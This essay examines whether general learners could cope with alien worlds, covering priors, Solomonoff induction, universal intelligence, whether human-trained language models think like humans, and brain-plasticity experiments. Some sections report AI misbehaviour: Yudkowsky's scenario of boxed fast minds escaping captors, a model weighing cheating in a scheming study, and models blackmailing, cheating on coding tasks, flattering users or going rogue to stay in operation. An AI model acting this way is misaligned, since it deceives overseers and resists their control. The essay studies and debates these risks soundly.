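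How much a misleading prior matters depends on the learner's task. If it only has to call heads or tails, the primed learner switches to tails after about 54 flips, even though its estimate of the bias is still far off. From then on it is right 93% of the time, the best possible rate. But learning eventually doesn't help if the learner's life depends on the first 50 flips. Yudkowsky makes a similar exception for a coin that really lands heads 73% of the time. The fixed predictor is right from the start, but Laplace's rule gets close within about a dozen flips, so the head start is worth little unless those early flips matter a great deal for survival.

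A motor cortex that worked like the primed learner would struggle to control an octopus's body at first and then improve, while one that worked like the fixed predictor would never gain control. Laplace's rule suggests a case in between. It updates after every flip, but when heads and tails strictly alternate, its prediction settles near 50% because it can learn any frequency but not the order of the flips. A motor cortex might likewise adjust to limbs of any length or strength but still be unable to coordinate eight boneless arms. If so, showing that people can adapt to a longer arm would tell us little about whether a human motor cortex could control an octopus's body.

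### Learners that must act

The coin example is easier than life in a body, because the coin keeps landing whatever anyone predicts, whereas a brain learns what its limbs can do mostly from the movements it tries. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that learning from one's own actions can go badly wrong. Their example uses AIXI, an ideal agent that treats every computable environment as possible and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. They give it a prior that strongly favours a world that is normal as long as the agent follows a certain routine, but never rewards it again if it departs from that routine. With this prior, the agent keeps to the routine as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so.

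Experience can't correct the mistake. While the agent follows its routine, the strange world and the ordinary one produce exactly the same observations, so its confidence in the strange world never falls. Leike and Hutter call this kind of prior dogmatic. Like the primed learner's prior, it gives the truth a probability above zero, but in practice it limits the agent as much as the fixed predictor's does. Offered several levers, such an agent could pull the same one for ever, as long as it gave some reward.

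A newborn brain could get stuck in the same way if it never tried the movements that would show it what its new arms can do. Human babies have some protection because they often wave their limbs for no obvious purpose. Leike and Hutter similarly suggest making AIXI explore more. But they add that an agent that explores enough to be sure of learning will take actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous, which would put a newborn on the sea floor at risk.

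### Solomonoff induction

People notice patterns that Laplace's rule misses. A person shown HTTHTTHTT soon becomes almost certain of the next flip, while the rule's estimate approaches a one-third chance of heads on every flip. Yudkowsky ranks predictors by how wide a range of orderly worlds they can learn. The fixed guess is at the bottom, followed by Laplace's rule, then humans, and finally Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964.

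Solomonoff induction treats every computer program as a possible explanation of what the learner has seen. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets it out as follows. Write the observations as a string of 0s and 1s, and choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The prior weight of a string *b* is:

*λ*(*b*) = the sum of 2^(−*ℓ*(*p*)) over all minimal programs *p* whose output begins with *b*

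Here *ℓ*(*p*) is the length of the program in bits, and a program is minimal if no shorter opening part of it would also print *b*. The result is roughly the chance that the computer would print *b* if fed random bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose only two programs fit the observations so far, one of 10 bits that prints 0 next and one of 13 bits that prints 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the next observation is 0 with probability 8/9.

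The best argument that a single learner could be general is that this method limits how many mistakes the learner can make. Suppose that a program of *K* bits generates everything the learner sees, and that the learner always predicts whichever bit has more weight. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight is at most 1 at the start, and the true program's weight stays at 2^(−*K*), so the learner can make at most *K* mistakes. If a 1,000-bit program generates its world, the learner will make no more than 1,000 wrong predictions, however long it runs.

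No machine can carry out the method. Calculating the weights would require knowing what every program will eventually print, and there is no general way to find out whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. No computable method has the same range either, according to *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. For any predictor that runs on a computer, someone could write a program that runs a copy of the predictor and prints the opposite of each prediction. The resulting world is perfectly orderly, since a program generates it, but the predictor is wrong every time.

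Taken literally, the claim that one learner can cope with *any* orderly world is false for every learner that a computer could run, including brains if a computer could simulate them. But the world that defeats a predictor is about as complex as the predictor, because the program that generates that world contains a copy of the predictor. The same paper shows that computable predictors exist for all sequences up to any chosen level of complexity, though a higher level requires a more complex predictor. A human brain is extremely complex, so it could in principle handle every world with reasonably simple laws, but its complexity doesn't show that it actually can.

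Solomonoff induction also depends on the choice of computer, known as the reference machine. On an ordinary computer, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s. Neth notes that on an odd enough computer the second program is shorter, since any operation can be built in as a basic one. After ten 0s, a learner using that computer would expect a 1.

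The usual reply is that the difference fades with experience. If a program of *c* bits lets one computer imitate the other, changing computers adds at most *c* bits to the length of any explanation, and so at most *c* mistakes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) accepts that the choice of computer matters for short sequences, and suggests reducing its effect by putting existing knowledge, even all of science, before the new observations. That might suit an adult scientist who arrives in a strange universe, but not a newborn, who knows no science.

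Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the usual answer to the problem of computability, which is to use approximations that a computer can run. Different approximations don't always come to agree, however much data they receive. Anyone who wants a usable method may therefore have to give up the guarantee that its starting assumptions will eventually stop mattering.

### Universal intelligence

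Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used the same ideas to define a measure of intelligence. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent *π* is:

Υ(*π*) = the sum of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*) over all environments *μ* in *E*

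*E* contains every computable environment in which the total reward can't exceed 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to some simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can do only one thing. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation does better, since many environments have at least that much regularity. If it also remembers the previous step, it can learn that alternating between two actions brings a reward. If it plans two steps ahead, it can learn to climb a playground slide, where climbing brings no reward but sliding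 down brings more than staying at the bottom. AIXI has the highest score possible.

Legg and Hutter's formula applies equally to a learner and a trained system, regardless of how each acquired its abilities. They accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked. Chollet's measure would give such a table a low score, because its builders had already put the answers in.

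Since Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, neither is this measure. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build. The dependence on a reference machine is worse here than for prediction. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine could change which of two agents ranks higher, but expected the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter later showed that the effect has no limit in general. Any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, gets almost the highest possible score under some reference machine, and AIXI scores close to zero under another. They call the measure subjective unless someone can say which machines are natural, and attempts to do so have failed.

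The preference for simplicity is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects basing the measure on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

The weighting is awkward for transfer tests because an agent could fail completely in a complex environment with no visible effect on its score. A full description of an octopus's body and the sea around it would surely take more than 1,000 bits, so that environment's weight would be less than 2^(−1,000). The weights for the Moon and the Earth would be just as negligible. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of our world do better in it. As with the coin, specific knowledge helps most when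 early mistakes have serious consequences.

### Simplicity in real networks

Neural networks seem to share some of the bias toward short explanations in Solomonoff's method. Goldblum and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, assigned to number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex, and larger versions of GPT-3 were more strongly biased toward simple sequences than smaller ones.

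GPT-3's preference for simple sequences is partly a property of the learner. GPT-3 might have picked up some of it from human text, but copies of the smaller GPT-2 with random weights also produced simple, repetitive sequences much more often than coin flips would.

The same researchers trained networks designed for images on tables of data, such as records of airline delays, by turning each column of a table into a pixel. Such networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. That was false for these images, but the networks still learned well. Training could overcome a mistaken assumption about space, at least in these networks, whereas LeCun predicted that a child with a scrambled optic nerve would never see properly.

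Goldblum and colleagues recommend building learners that can represent almost anything but start with a mild preference for simple answers. They tried this by combining a small image network, which did better on small datasets, with a larger one, which did better on a big dataset. A penalty favoured the small network's answers unless the data gave good reason to use the large one's. The combination did well on datasets of both sizes. The design is like the primed learner's, since evidence can override the preference.

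These results don't show how a learner would cope with an alien world, since airline delays and photographs come from the same universe. The researchers themselves attribute the results to structure that real datasets share. A preference for simplicity also isn't enough if the learner can't carry out the simple rule. Transformers do a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text they produce, and the paper cites several simple recursive problems (ones whose rules apply to their own results) that they fail to solve. Writing out intermediate steps helps, but only up to the length of text the model can take into account.

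A looser idea of generality avoids some of these problems. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) compares intelligence to strength, which is a useful concept because people with strong arms tend to have strong legs. Mental abilities are also correlated. The correlation between verbal and math scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, is 0.72. The post adds that general learners with plenty of data and computing power have usually beaten AI systems that relied on knowledge experts had written in by hand. This is good evidence that one learner can handle many tasks on Earth. But mental abilities are correlated partly because of schooling and health, so the correlation might not hold in a world where neither helped much.

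### The Moon and the console

Yudkowsky argues that people can function on the Moon because it resembles the Earth at a deep enough level. An electron there has the same charge as it had yesterday, and learning from experience still works. An octopus can't walk on the Moon, and he takes this as a sign that humans solve a much more general problem than octopuses do.

Yudkowsky's Moon example supports his point about order better than his point about brains. The Moon obeys the same physical laws as the Earth, and the astronauts who went there brought their own air and depended on thousands of engineers. Octopuses have had no such help. Yudkowsky could answer that octopuses have no engineers because they are less intelligent, and he would probably be right, but then the evidence is that humans built the spacecraft, and their walking on the Moon adds little to it.

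On the octopus case, he argues that it matters little whether the motor cortex can adapt, since people have other ways to learn. They learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, so they could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console by deliberate practice. They could also train a program to control the arms, using software such as Chollet's Keras.

But someone operating a console still has their own hands and eyes, which the thought experiment takes away. A brain inside the octopus would have to send every command through the motor cortex, which, on this assumption, can't adapt. The console example shows that deliberate learning can bypass a specialised part of the brain when there is another route to the outside world. It leaves open what would happen without another route, and whether an infant that had never managed to control anything would develop deliberate learning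 at all.

Yudkowsky admits that human thinking has limits. He writes that "the human stops working" in a universe where the next electron's charge is unrelated to the charges of earlier ones. This barely weakens his view, because no learner could succeed there. The harder cases are worlds with short, exact laws of a kind that human brains aren't disposed to notice. The world of HHT and TTH is a tiny example, though a person would quickly find its pattern. A world with four dimensions of space might be an example that people would actually find hard.

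His argument doesn't settle how people would do in such worlds. The guarantee about mistakes applies to Solomonoff induction, and he doesn't prove that the brain closely approximates it. He ranks humans above Laplace's rule because they can see more patterns, but that doesn't show how many they miss. Legg and Hutter were more cautious. They expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but noted that much of the brain is specialised for signals from the human senses. They wrote that it was difficult to know without experiments whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

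## The view that such tests say little about AI raised on human culture

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about how a human brain would do among octopuses, but both treat the answer as relevant to AI. Others think it is barely relevant, because today's language models learned from human writing and work among people, so they are not minds that have been moved to an unfamiliar world. Some who hold this view think models are too much like us for the comparison to work, while others think models are not minds at all.

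### Three disanalogies

A human brain in an octopus's body would have to form its own concepts of suckers, currents and tasting with its arms, whereas a language model gets its concepts from people who already had them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), argues that a model has to learn early in training what words such as "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean, so those concepts are already there as its motives take shape. Natural selection, by contrast, couldn't have made our ancestors care directly about genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. Researchers who look inside models often find features that people recognise, though Carlsmith warns of serious selection effects in this evidence, since a feature that matches no human idea is hard to spot.

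Models are also mostly used in the world that produced their training text. The octopus case takes a brain out of the surroundings it evolved for, whereas a chatbot answers people much like the ones who wrote what it learned from. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that testing a server in a desert without power, or a self-driving car in a chess tournament, would be as unfair as judging people by how they cope in interstellar space.

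The remaining difference is in where aims come from. A brain in an octopus would still feel hunger and fear and want company, because evolution gave it those drives before it had any experience. A network with random weights has no such drives, so any aims the finished model has come from training. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, find this reassuring. Natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, while AI training adjusts every connection in the network. They think this makes training more like an upbringing than like evolution. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will almost certainly think so too.

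But that child also has inborn social drives, and may adopt the local morality partly because of them. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* treats such drives as a possible starting point for designing safe AI, but describes finding code that would produce good social motives as an unsolved problem. A model could therefore have the child's upbringing without the drives that may make it work. Being raised on human culture is a good reason not to use the octopus case as a guide to an AI's aims, but it doesn't show that those aims will be human.

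### Humans in an alien box

Yudkowsky described his own thought experiment about a mind moved to a different world in a 2023 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*. He asked Fridman to imagine being a human in a box in a world of aliens, and thinking much faster than they do. The human stands for the AI and the aliens for us.

Yudkowsky has told the story in several forms. In a follow-up Q&A for the Bankless podcast, the newcomers are a civilisation of a billion copies of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the last century. They think at 10,000 times human speed and start out connected to our internet. Yudkowsky says they would soon want machinery of their own because human hands are so slow. An hour for us would be about 14 months for them. In *That Alien Message*, an animation adapted from one of his essays, humans learn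 that they live in a simulation run by less intelligent, five-dimensional aliens. They study the aliens for millions of subjective years, then escape by exploiting weaknesses in the aliens' systems to make self-replicating machines.

The story makes a large gap in ability easier to picture. It's hard to imagine a mind several times more intelligent than von Neumann's, but easy to imagine having a whole day to think while a captor speaks one sentence. The captors needn't be aliens for this to work. The alien setting explains why the people in the box would want to get out and change things, since they have human aims and the society around them doesn't share them.

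A listener objected to this analogy in the LessWrong forum's thread on the interview, *Dangers of AI and the end of human civilization*. The listener thought it illustrated a gap in ability well but assumed that AI would be alien, which is the point in dispute. The listener argued that a model trained on human text has human concepts from the start, so a fairer analogy would put a sped-up von Neumann in a box in a *human* world. The listener doubted that he would try to kill everyone, even if he strongly opposed something like factory farming.

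Fridman had pressed a similar point in the interview. Yudkowsky replied, as the thread quotes him, that the text is only a "shadow" of real humanness. An alien could learn from it what people are like inside, but learning to predict the text doesn't turn a system into a person. The listener answered that different methods of finding a function's highest point usually find the same one, so it shouldn't matter that a training algorithm produced the AI and evolution produced us. Another commenter pointed out that such methods find only a nearby peak, which depends on where the search starts. Very different minds might therefore predict human text equally well.

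In another reply in the thread, a commenter argued that most possible minds are unlike ours. This argument has the same weakness as LeCun's count of visual tasks, because the number of possible minds is weak evidence of which ones human text tends to produce. The commenter conceded that an AI made by people would not be a random pick from all possible minds.

The listener was right that the story isn't evidence about what an AI will want. Yudkowsky needs a separate argument for that, and he has one. But the story is still worrying even if the mind in question is human, because a person with a grievance and a 10,000-fold advantage in speed could do a great deal of harm.

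### Carlsmith on human-likeness

Carlsmith discussed the separate argument in a December 2025 talk based on his essay. He works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but was speaking for himself. The argument comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Carlsmith's reconstruction, current methods will produce AIs with a messy set of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training. Such an AI would most want a world that people would find worthless, and a superintelligent one could take over and create it.

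He isn't sure that the drives will be so strange. Human concepts are available to the model, and its different personas seem to correspond to human ideas of good and bad. Developers have also found it fairly easy to make decent assistants whose good behaviour carries over, imperfectly, to new situations. He complains that pessimists count only the evidence that supports their view. Many of them became more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved erratically in 2023. If that was evidence of alien drives, he says, the scarcity of similar incidents since is evidence against them.

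Another of his examples is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write bad code also behaved badly in unrelated ways, as if it were imitating the kind of person who would write such code. The result is strange, because a human programmer would not turn wicked after a few weeks of sloppy work, but its strangeness depends on human ideas about character.

On the other side, Carlsmith notes that models are built very differently from brains and sometimes behave very oddly. He showed the audience a model's private reasoning from an OpenAI and Apollo Research study of scheming. While considering whether to cheat on a task, the model repeated phrases such as "they parted illusions" and "disclaim marinade". He said this could reasonably give the impression of an alien mind that might betray you. He thinks it plausible that AI motives really are alien and will remain so in more powerful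 systems.

Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what follows. An image classifier can mistake a gorilla for a school bus after small changes to the picture that would fool no human, yet still classify ordinary new pictures well enough to be useful. Likewise, an AI with strange motives will behave strangely in *some* situations, but to predict a catastrophe, one also has to show that it will do so in the situations that matter, and in a catastrophic way. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares show neither in their book. An AI with unlimited power to pursue its goals might need exactly the right ones, but he would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to go rogue, and approximately right motives might be enough for that. He still finds it frightening to rely on powerful AIs that nobody understands.

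Human-like motives wouldn't remove the danger either. Carlsmith would not trust a human with unlimited power, and he points out that an AI's situation would be "really messed up" for a person. Some precautions developers want to take with AI would be unethical to take with people, and a human-like persona might react to them as a person would. So even a model with thoroughly human concepts is in one sense displaced, because no human has ever been in its position.

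### Intelligence in the human record

Some social scientists go further and say that asking what a language model would do in another world is a mistake, because the model isn't the sort of thing that has intelligence of its own. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and nobody considers the price intelligent. A large model similarly compresses human text and pictures, and lets people rearrange the result. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

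By contrast, Farrell and colleagues say, people and other animals act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. Imitation would be pointless if nobody innovated. Cosma Shalizi (2025), a co-author, writes more bluntly on his website that language models are less minds than a new form of information retrieval. On this account, a transfer test of a language model makes little sense, because the model is a tool for retrieving information, like a library catalogue.

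Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle have the abilities of an agent, since brains do. They wrote in March 2025 that existing systems were very far from having these abilities and that larger models of the same design would not gain them. That part of their argument depends on the state of the technology, and it weakens as developers train models to act, check the results and try again.

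Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, defend a similar conclusion with experiments. Harry Collins is a sociologist who spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. He once sent some of them a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One thought it was professionally done, but they all recognised it as fringe science and ignored it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the style was subtly wrong. Collins and Thorne argue that experts learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to each other in small groups. Language models have no access to those conversations, they argue, so a model can copy the judgement only after people have written it down.

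Collins and Thorne use the Monty Hall problem to show how a model can seem to become more intelligent without reasoning any better. A contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. A year or so later, models got this right. Collins and Thorne think this happened because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had corrected the answer by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning.

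To test this, they wrote a new version in April 2025, in which survivors of an apocalypse play the game. All 20 models on their panel recommended switching. All ten people who gave usable answers considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Someone who wants a goat should stay with the first box, which has a two-in-three chance of holding one, or ask for the open box, as one person did.

The comparison is slightly biased against the models. Collins and Thorne excluded four of the 14 human replies, two because they gave no reasons and two because they got stuck on the original puzzle. None of those four seems to have mentioned the value of a goat, so the human score is closer to ten out of 14. The models' advice is also correct for anyone who wants the car, which is the usual aim of the game. Still, ten out of 14 against none out of 20 is a large difference, and it fits other cases in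 which a model seemed to answer a famous puzzle instead of the question asked. When Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, that someone had put a *dead* cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, it gave a 50% chance that the cat would be alive a day later.

It is less clear what the difference shows. Collins and Thorne predict that models will pass the apocalypse test within a year or two of people discussing the paper. A later success wouldn't settle whether they are right, because they would credit it to the discussion, but a model that had become better at reasoning would pass too. One of their own results is also awkward for their view. Collins kept the doors opaque but had the goats leave droppings on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled this perfectly, which Collins and Thorne call a puzzle.

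They conclude that models fail on any new kind of question that the written record doesn't discuss. But they allow an exception for "hypernormal" sciences, such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on the rules that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Machine discoveries in mathematics might also fall under this exception, but widening it too far would leave the claim with little content.

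Collins and Thorne also decline to consider whether human understanding might consist of absorbing what others have said. People depend on a written record too, and an engineer could do little without textbooks or colleagues. Anyone who takes this dependence to show that the intelligence is "in the humans, not the LLMs" has to explain why it doesn't also show that the engineer's intelligence is in other engineers. Collins and Thorne could answer that the engineer can add something new to the record. Their claim would then depend on whether models can do the same, rather than on where the models' knowledge came from.

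### What human data may not supply

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from human data. They argue that a network that learns to predict millions of writers has no need to become like any of them. They imagine an actress who learns to predict each individual drunk in a particular bar. She would not get drunk by doing so, and if she did, her predictions would suffer because she might confuse one customer with another. They add that people often predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, but this works because human brains are alike, and a new network is nothing like a brain.

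This shows that a predictor can differ from what it predicts, but not that it must. The analogy also has the same flaw as the box. The actress had a life and wishes of her own before she walked into the bar, but a new network has neither, so there may be no one behind the characters it plays. Developers then train the model to play one character, the helpful assistant, in millions of exchanges. That character might remain a performance, or it might become most of what the model is.

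In another part of the supplement, *If AIs are trained on human data...*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training on human data makes an AI more likely to care about human ideas, but say this hardly helps. They compare it to monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare but will still never do it. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks that having the concept early makes it more likely to become part of the system's motives. Neither side can say how much more likely.

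Another reply concerns situations that no human text describes. Farrell and colleagues themselves say that large models tend to be least accurate where the training data was thin or the situation is entirely new. This makes transfer tests more relevant if AI systems will meet many new situations, including some they create themselves. A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that an AI that searches hard for the best plan will tend to find strange options, and that minds that agree in ordinary life may disagree badly about them. Another described an AI that invents a new and more efficient kind of AI, which its developers then hurry to put in charge. The learner itself would then have changed, so its predecessor's good behaviour would be weak evidence of how the new system would behave. Carlsmith agreed that such a change would be a great reason to worry. He would prefer to test a system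 thoroughly and then give it new powers without changing its abilities at the same time, much as one wouldn't give a trusted colleague a mind-altering drug on the first day of a dangerous job.

A capable system also need not keep the concepts it started with. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that a more advanced system would keep roughly our idea of a dog, since there may be no better way to tell what people would call a dog. But people have replaced their theoretical concepts in physics and mathematics many times since ancient Greece, and a system that surpassed us would probably replace them again. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as social technology* (2026) repeats that it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, though it accepts that some of the models' internal abstractions may match no human concept. Models also no longer learn only from human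 text, since developers now train them on computer-generated mathematics problems and on the judgements of other AI models, as Yudkowsky and Soares note.

### Evidence that would decide

Researchers could test the claim that the intelligence is in the human record by writing pairs of new puzzles that people find equally hard. They would publish one puzzle from each pair, let people discuss it, and keep the other secret. They would then give both to successive generations of models. If Collins and Thorne are right, scores will rise on the published puzzles and stay flat on the secret ones. If scores rise equally on both, the models have improved at something that isn't in the human record.

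For concepts, researchers could sample features at random from models of increasing ability, to avoid favoring the features that happen to make sense to them. They could then check whether people's descriptions of those features predict what the models do. A steady success rate would support the first disanalogy, while a falling one, especially in physics and mathematics, would suggest that models rely less on human concepts as they improve.

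Motives are harder to assess because the two sides interpret the same incidents differently. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and flattery of users as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all distinctly human vices. But a system might flatter or cheat because human writing is full of flattery and cheating, or because doing so raised its score in training. To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of one network on different bodies of text, give them all the same further training and compare how they misbehave. Misbehaviour that varied with the text would support the view that the motives are human-like. If the same odd aims appeared in every copy, they would have to come from the network or the scoring.

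A model going rogue for a long-term goal that seemed really alien would be more direct evidence of alien motives, and would count heavily against the third view. Carlsmith had not seen a worrying case of this by late 2025. When models have gone rogue in tests, he writes, they have mostly done so for reasons that people can follow, such as finishing a task, playing a persona or staying in operation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because developers train models to behave well and a scheming model would try to look safe. Barnett and colleagues object that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. But we trust the coworker because we know a lot about people, whereas what AI systems are like is the question at issue.

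None of these results would directly show whether transfer tests are useful. To find out, researchers would have to take many models of similar general ability and compare how well each does in unfamiliar worlds, such as the games of ARC-AGI-3, with how it behaves among people. If performance in those worlds predicted behavior among people, the tests would be informative even about AI that learned everything it knows from us.

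## How far brains adapt to changed senses and bodies

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a brain's built-in expectations would only slow its learning in an unfamiliar body or prevent it. No one has tested this by putting a human brain in an octopus's body, but researchers have connected animals' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, given people goggles that turn their view upside down, and fitted people with extra thumbs. Experiments that begin around birth come closest to testing a learner rather than a trained system, because an adult who puts on inverting goggles already has decades of practice at seeing.

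### Sight in the hearing pathway

Signals from the eyes and ears pass through separate relays in the thalamus, deep in the brain, to the visual and auditory cortex. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT redirected signals from the eyes to the auditory relay in newborn ferrets, whose brains are so immature that fibres from the thalamus have not yet grown into the cortex. The day after birth, the researchers cut the fibres that carry signals from the ears to the auditory relay and destroyed one of the optic nerve's usual targets. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the vacant relay, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex. According to *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, similar operations can send visual signals to the touch relay.

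*Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) compared six rewired adult ferrets with normal adults. In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at a particular angle, and cells that prefer the same angle sit together in patches. Cells in the rewired auditory cortex were just as selective and also formed patches, but the patches were larger and less regular, and the points around which all the angles meet were a quarter as dense. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* had already reported that the rewired region contained a two-dimensional map of the retina. That region normally maps the pitch of sounds, which has one dimension.

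To test whether the animals could see with their auditory cortex, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur rewired only one side of the brain in another group of ferrets. As Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains, they trained the ferrets to go left when the normal side detected a light and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. A ferret that experienced it as a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped responding to lights on that side, though they still responded to sounds.

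The adaptation was imperfect. Rewired ferrets could tell coarse stripes from fine ones, but their vision was less sharp than normal. Pallas and Yuting Mao later found that the rewired cortex also processed sound less well, according to Georgia State University.

Many neuroscientists took the ferret results as evidence that young cortex can take on almost any function. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, disagree. They think the visual and auditory cortex already perform similar operations on whatever signals they receive, and they doubt that the result would have been the same in the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently. If much of the sensory cortex does run the same routine on different inputs, it might also be able to interpret unfamiliar ones, which would still be encouraging for a general learner. However, the ferrets' cortex had an easier task than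 it would have had after LeCun's imagined surgery, because its signals came from ordinary eyes and fibres from neighbouring points in the eye stayed roughly together.

Makin and Krakauer report that most babies who have strokes around the time of birth develop lifelong disabilities, which is evidence against the idea that any part of a newborn's cortex can do any job. Some children do recover normal language after damage to the left side of the brain by relying on the matching areas on the right. However, those areas play some part in language in healthy people too, so they already had some of the ability they needed. Poor recovery is also hard to interpret, because strokes destroy connections between regions that the brain may have needed to adapt.

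### Pictures on the skin and in sound

In the 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues built a dental chair that let blind people feel pictures. Its back held 400 small vibrators in a 20-by-20 grid, connected to a television camera. Each vibrator buzzed against the sitter's skin whenever its part of the picture was bright. In *Seeing with the skin*, White, Saunders and colleagues report testing the chair on 30 blind adults, 25 of them blind from birth, and on more than 50 sighted people.

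At first, the participants had to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With a fixed camera and no feedback, they were still close to guessing after 60 attempts. When they could move the camera and the experimenters corrected their mistakes, they got every answer right by the third set of 18 attempts and usually took a second or less. Seven people blind from birth then practised for more than 40 hours each with about 25 objects, such as a telephone and a coffee cup. They could take 15 minutes to identify a new object at first, but often needed only ten seconds by the fifth encounter. They also got faster at learning new objects, so they weren't just memorising each one.

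People who controlled the camera began to describe objects in front of them instead of sensations on their backs. Some ducked when someone turned the zoom lever and the picture suddenly grew larger. A psychologist blind from birth had taught students for years that nearby objects look bigger, but he first experienced this in the chair.

White and colleagues found that blind people and blindfolded sighted people learned about equally quickly. People blind from birth had no visual memories to translate the vibrations into, so their success is good evidence that a brain can learn to use a new kind of spatial signal. But they were adults who already knew about objects and space from touch. The chair also kept the picture's layout, so neighbouring points in the scene fell on neighbouring patches of skin.

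A device called The vOICe changes the layout more. It scans a picture from left to right and turns it into sound, with higher points producing higher notes. In *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility*, Kucinkas, Retsa and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn this code easily because they naturally associate high notes with high places. They randomly assigned 60 sighted adults to three groups. One group learned the usual code, another learned a version in which pitch showed left-right position and time showed height, and the third learned an arbitrary tone for each picture.

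On their first attempts during training, people were right 90% of the time with the usual code, 84% with the swapped one and 72% with the arbitrary tones. After less than half an hour of training, the first two groups could recognise some new pictures at better than chance, though far less reliably than familiar ones. The usual code was about nine percentage points ahead in the final test, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage.

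*Perceiving depth beyond sight* offers a clearer comparison between natural and unnatural codes. Participants used sounds that conveyed an object's depth and height. Before training, those given a code designed to feel natural did better than those given a swapped version, but after brief training the two groups did about equally well. We would expect this if a wrong prior slows learning without preventing it. Participants who were blind or had impaired sight took longer to train than sighted ones, unlike in the dental-chair experiment.

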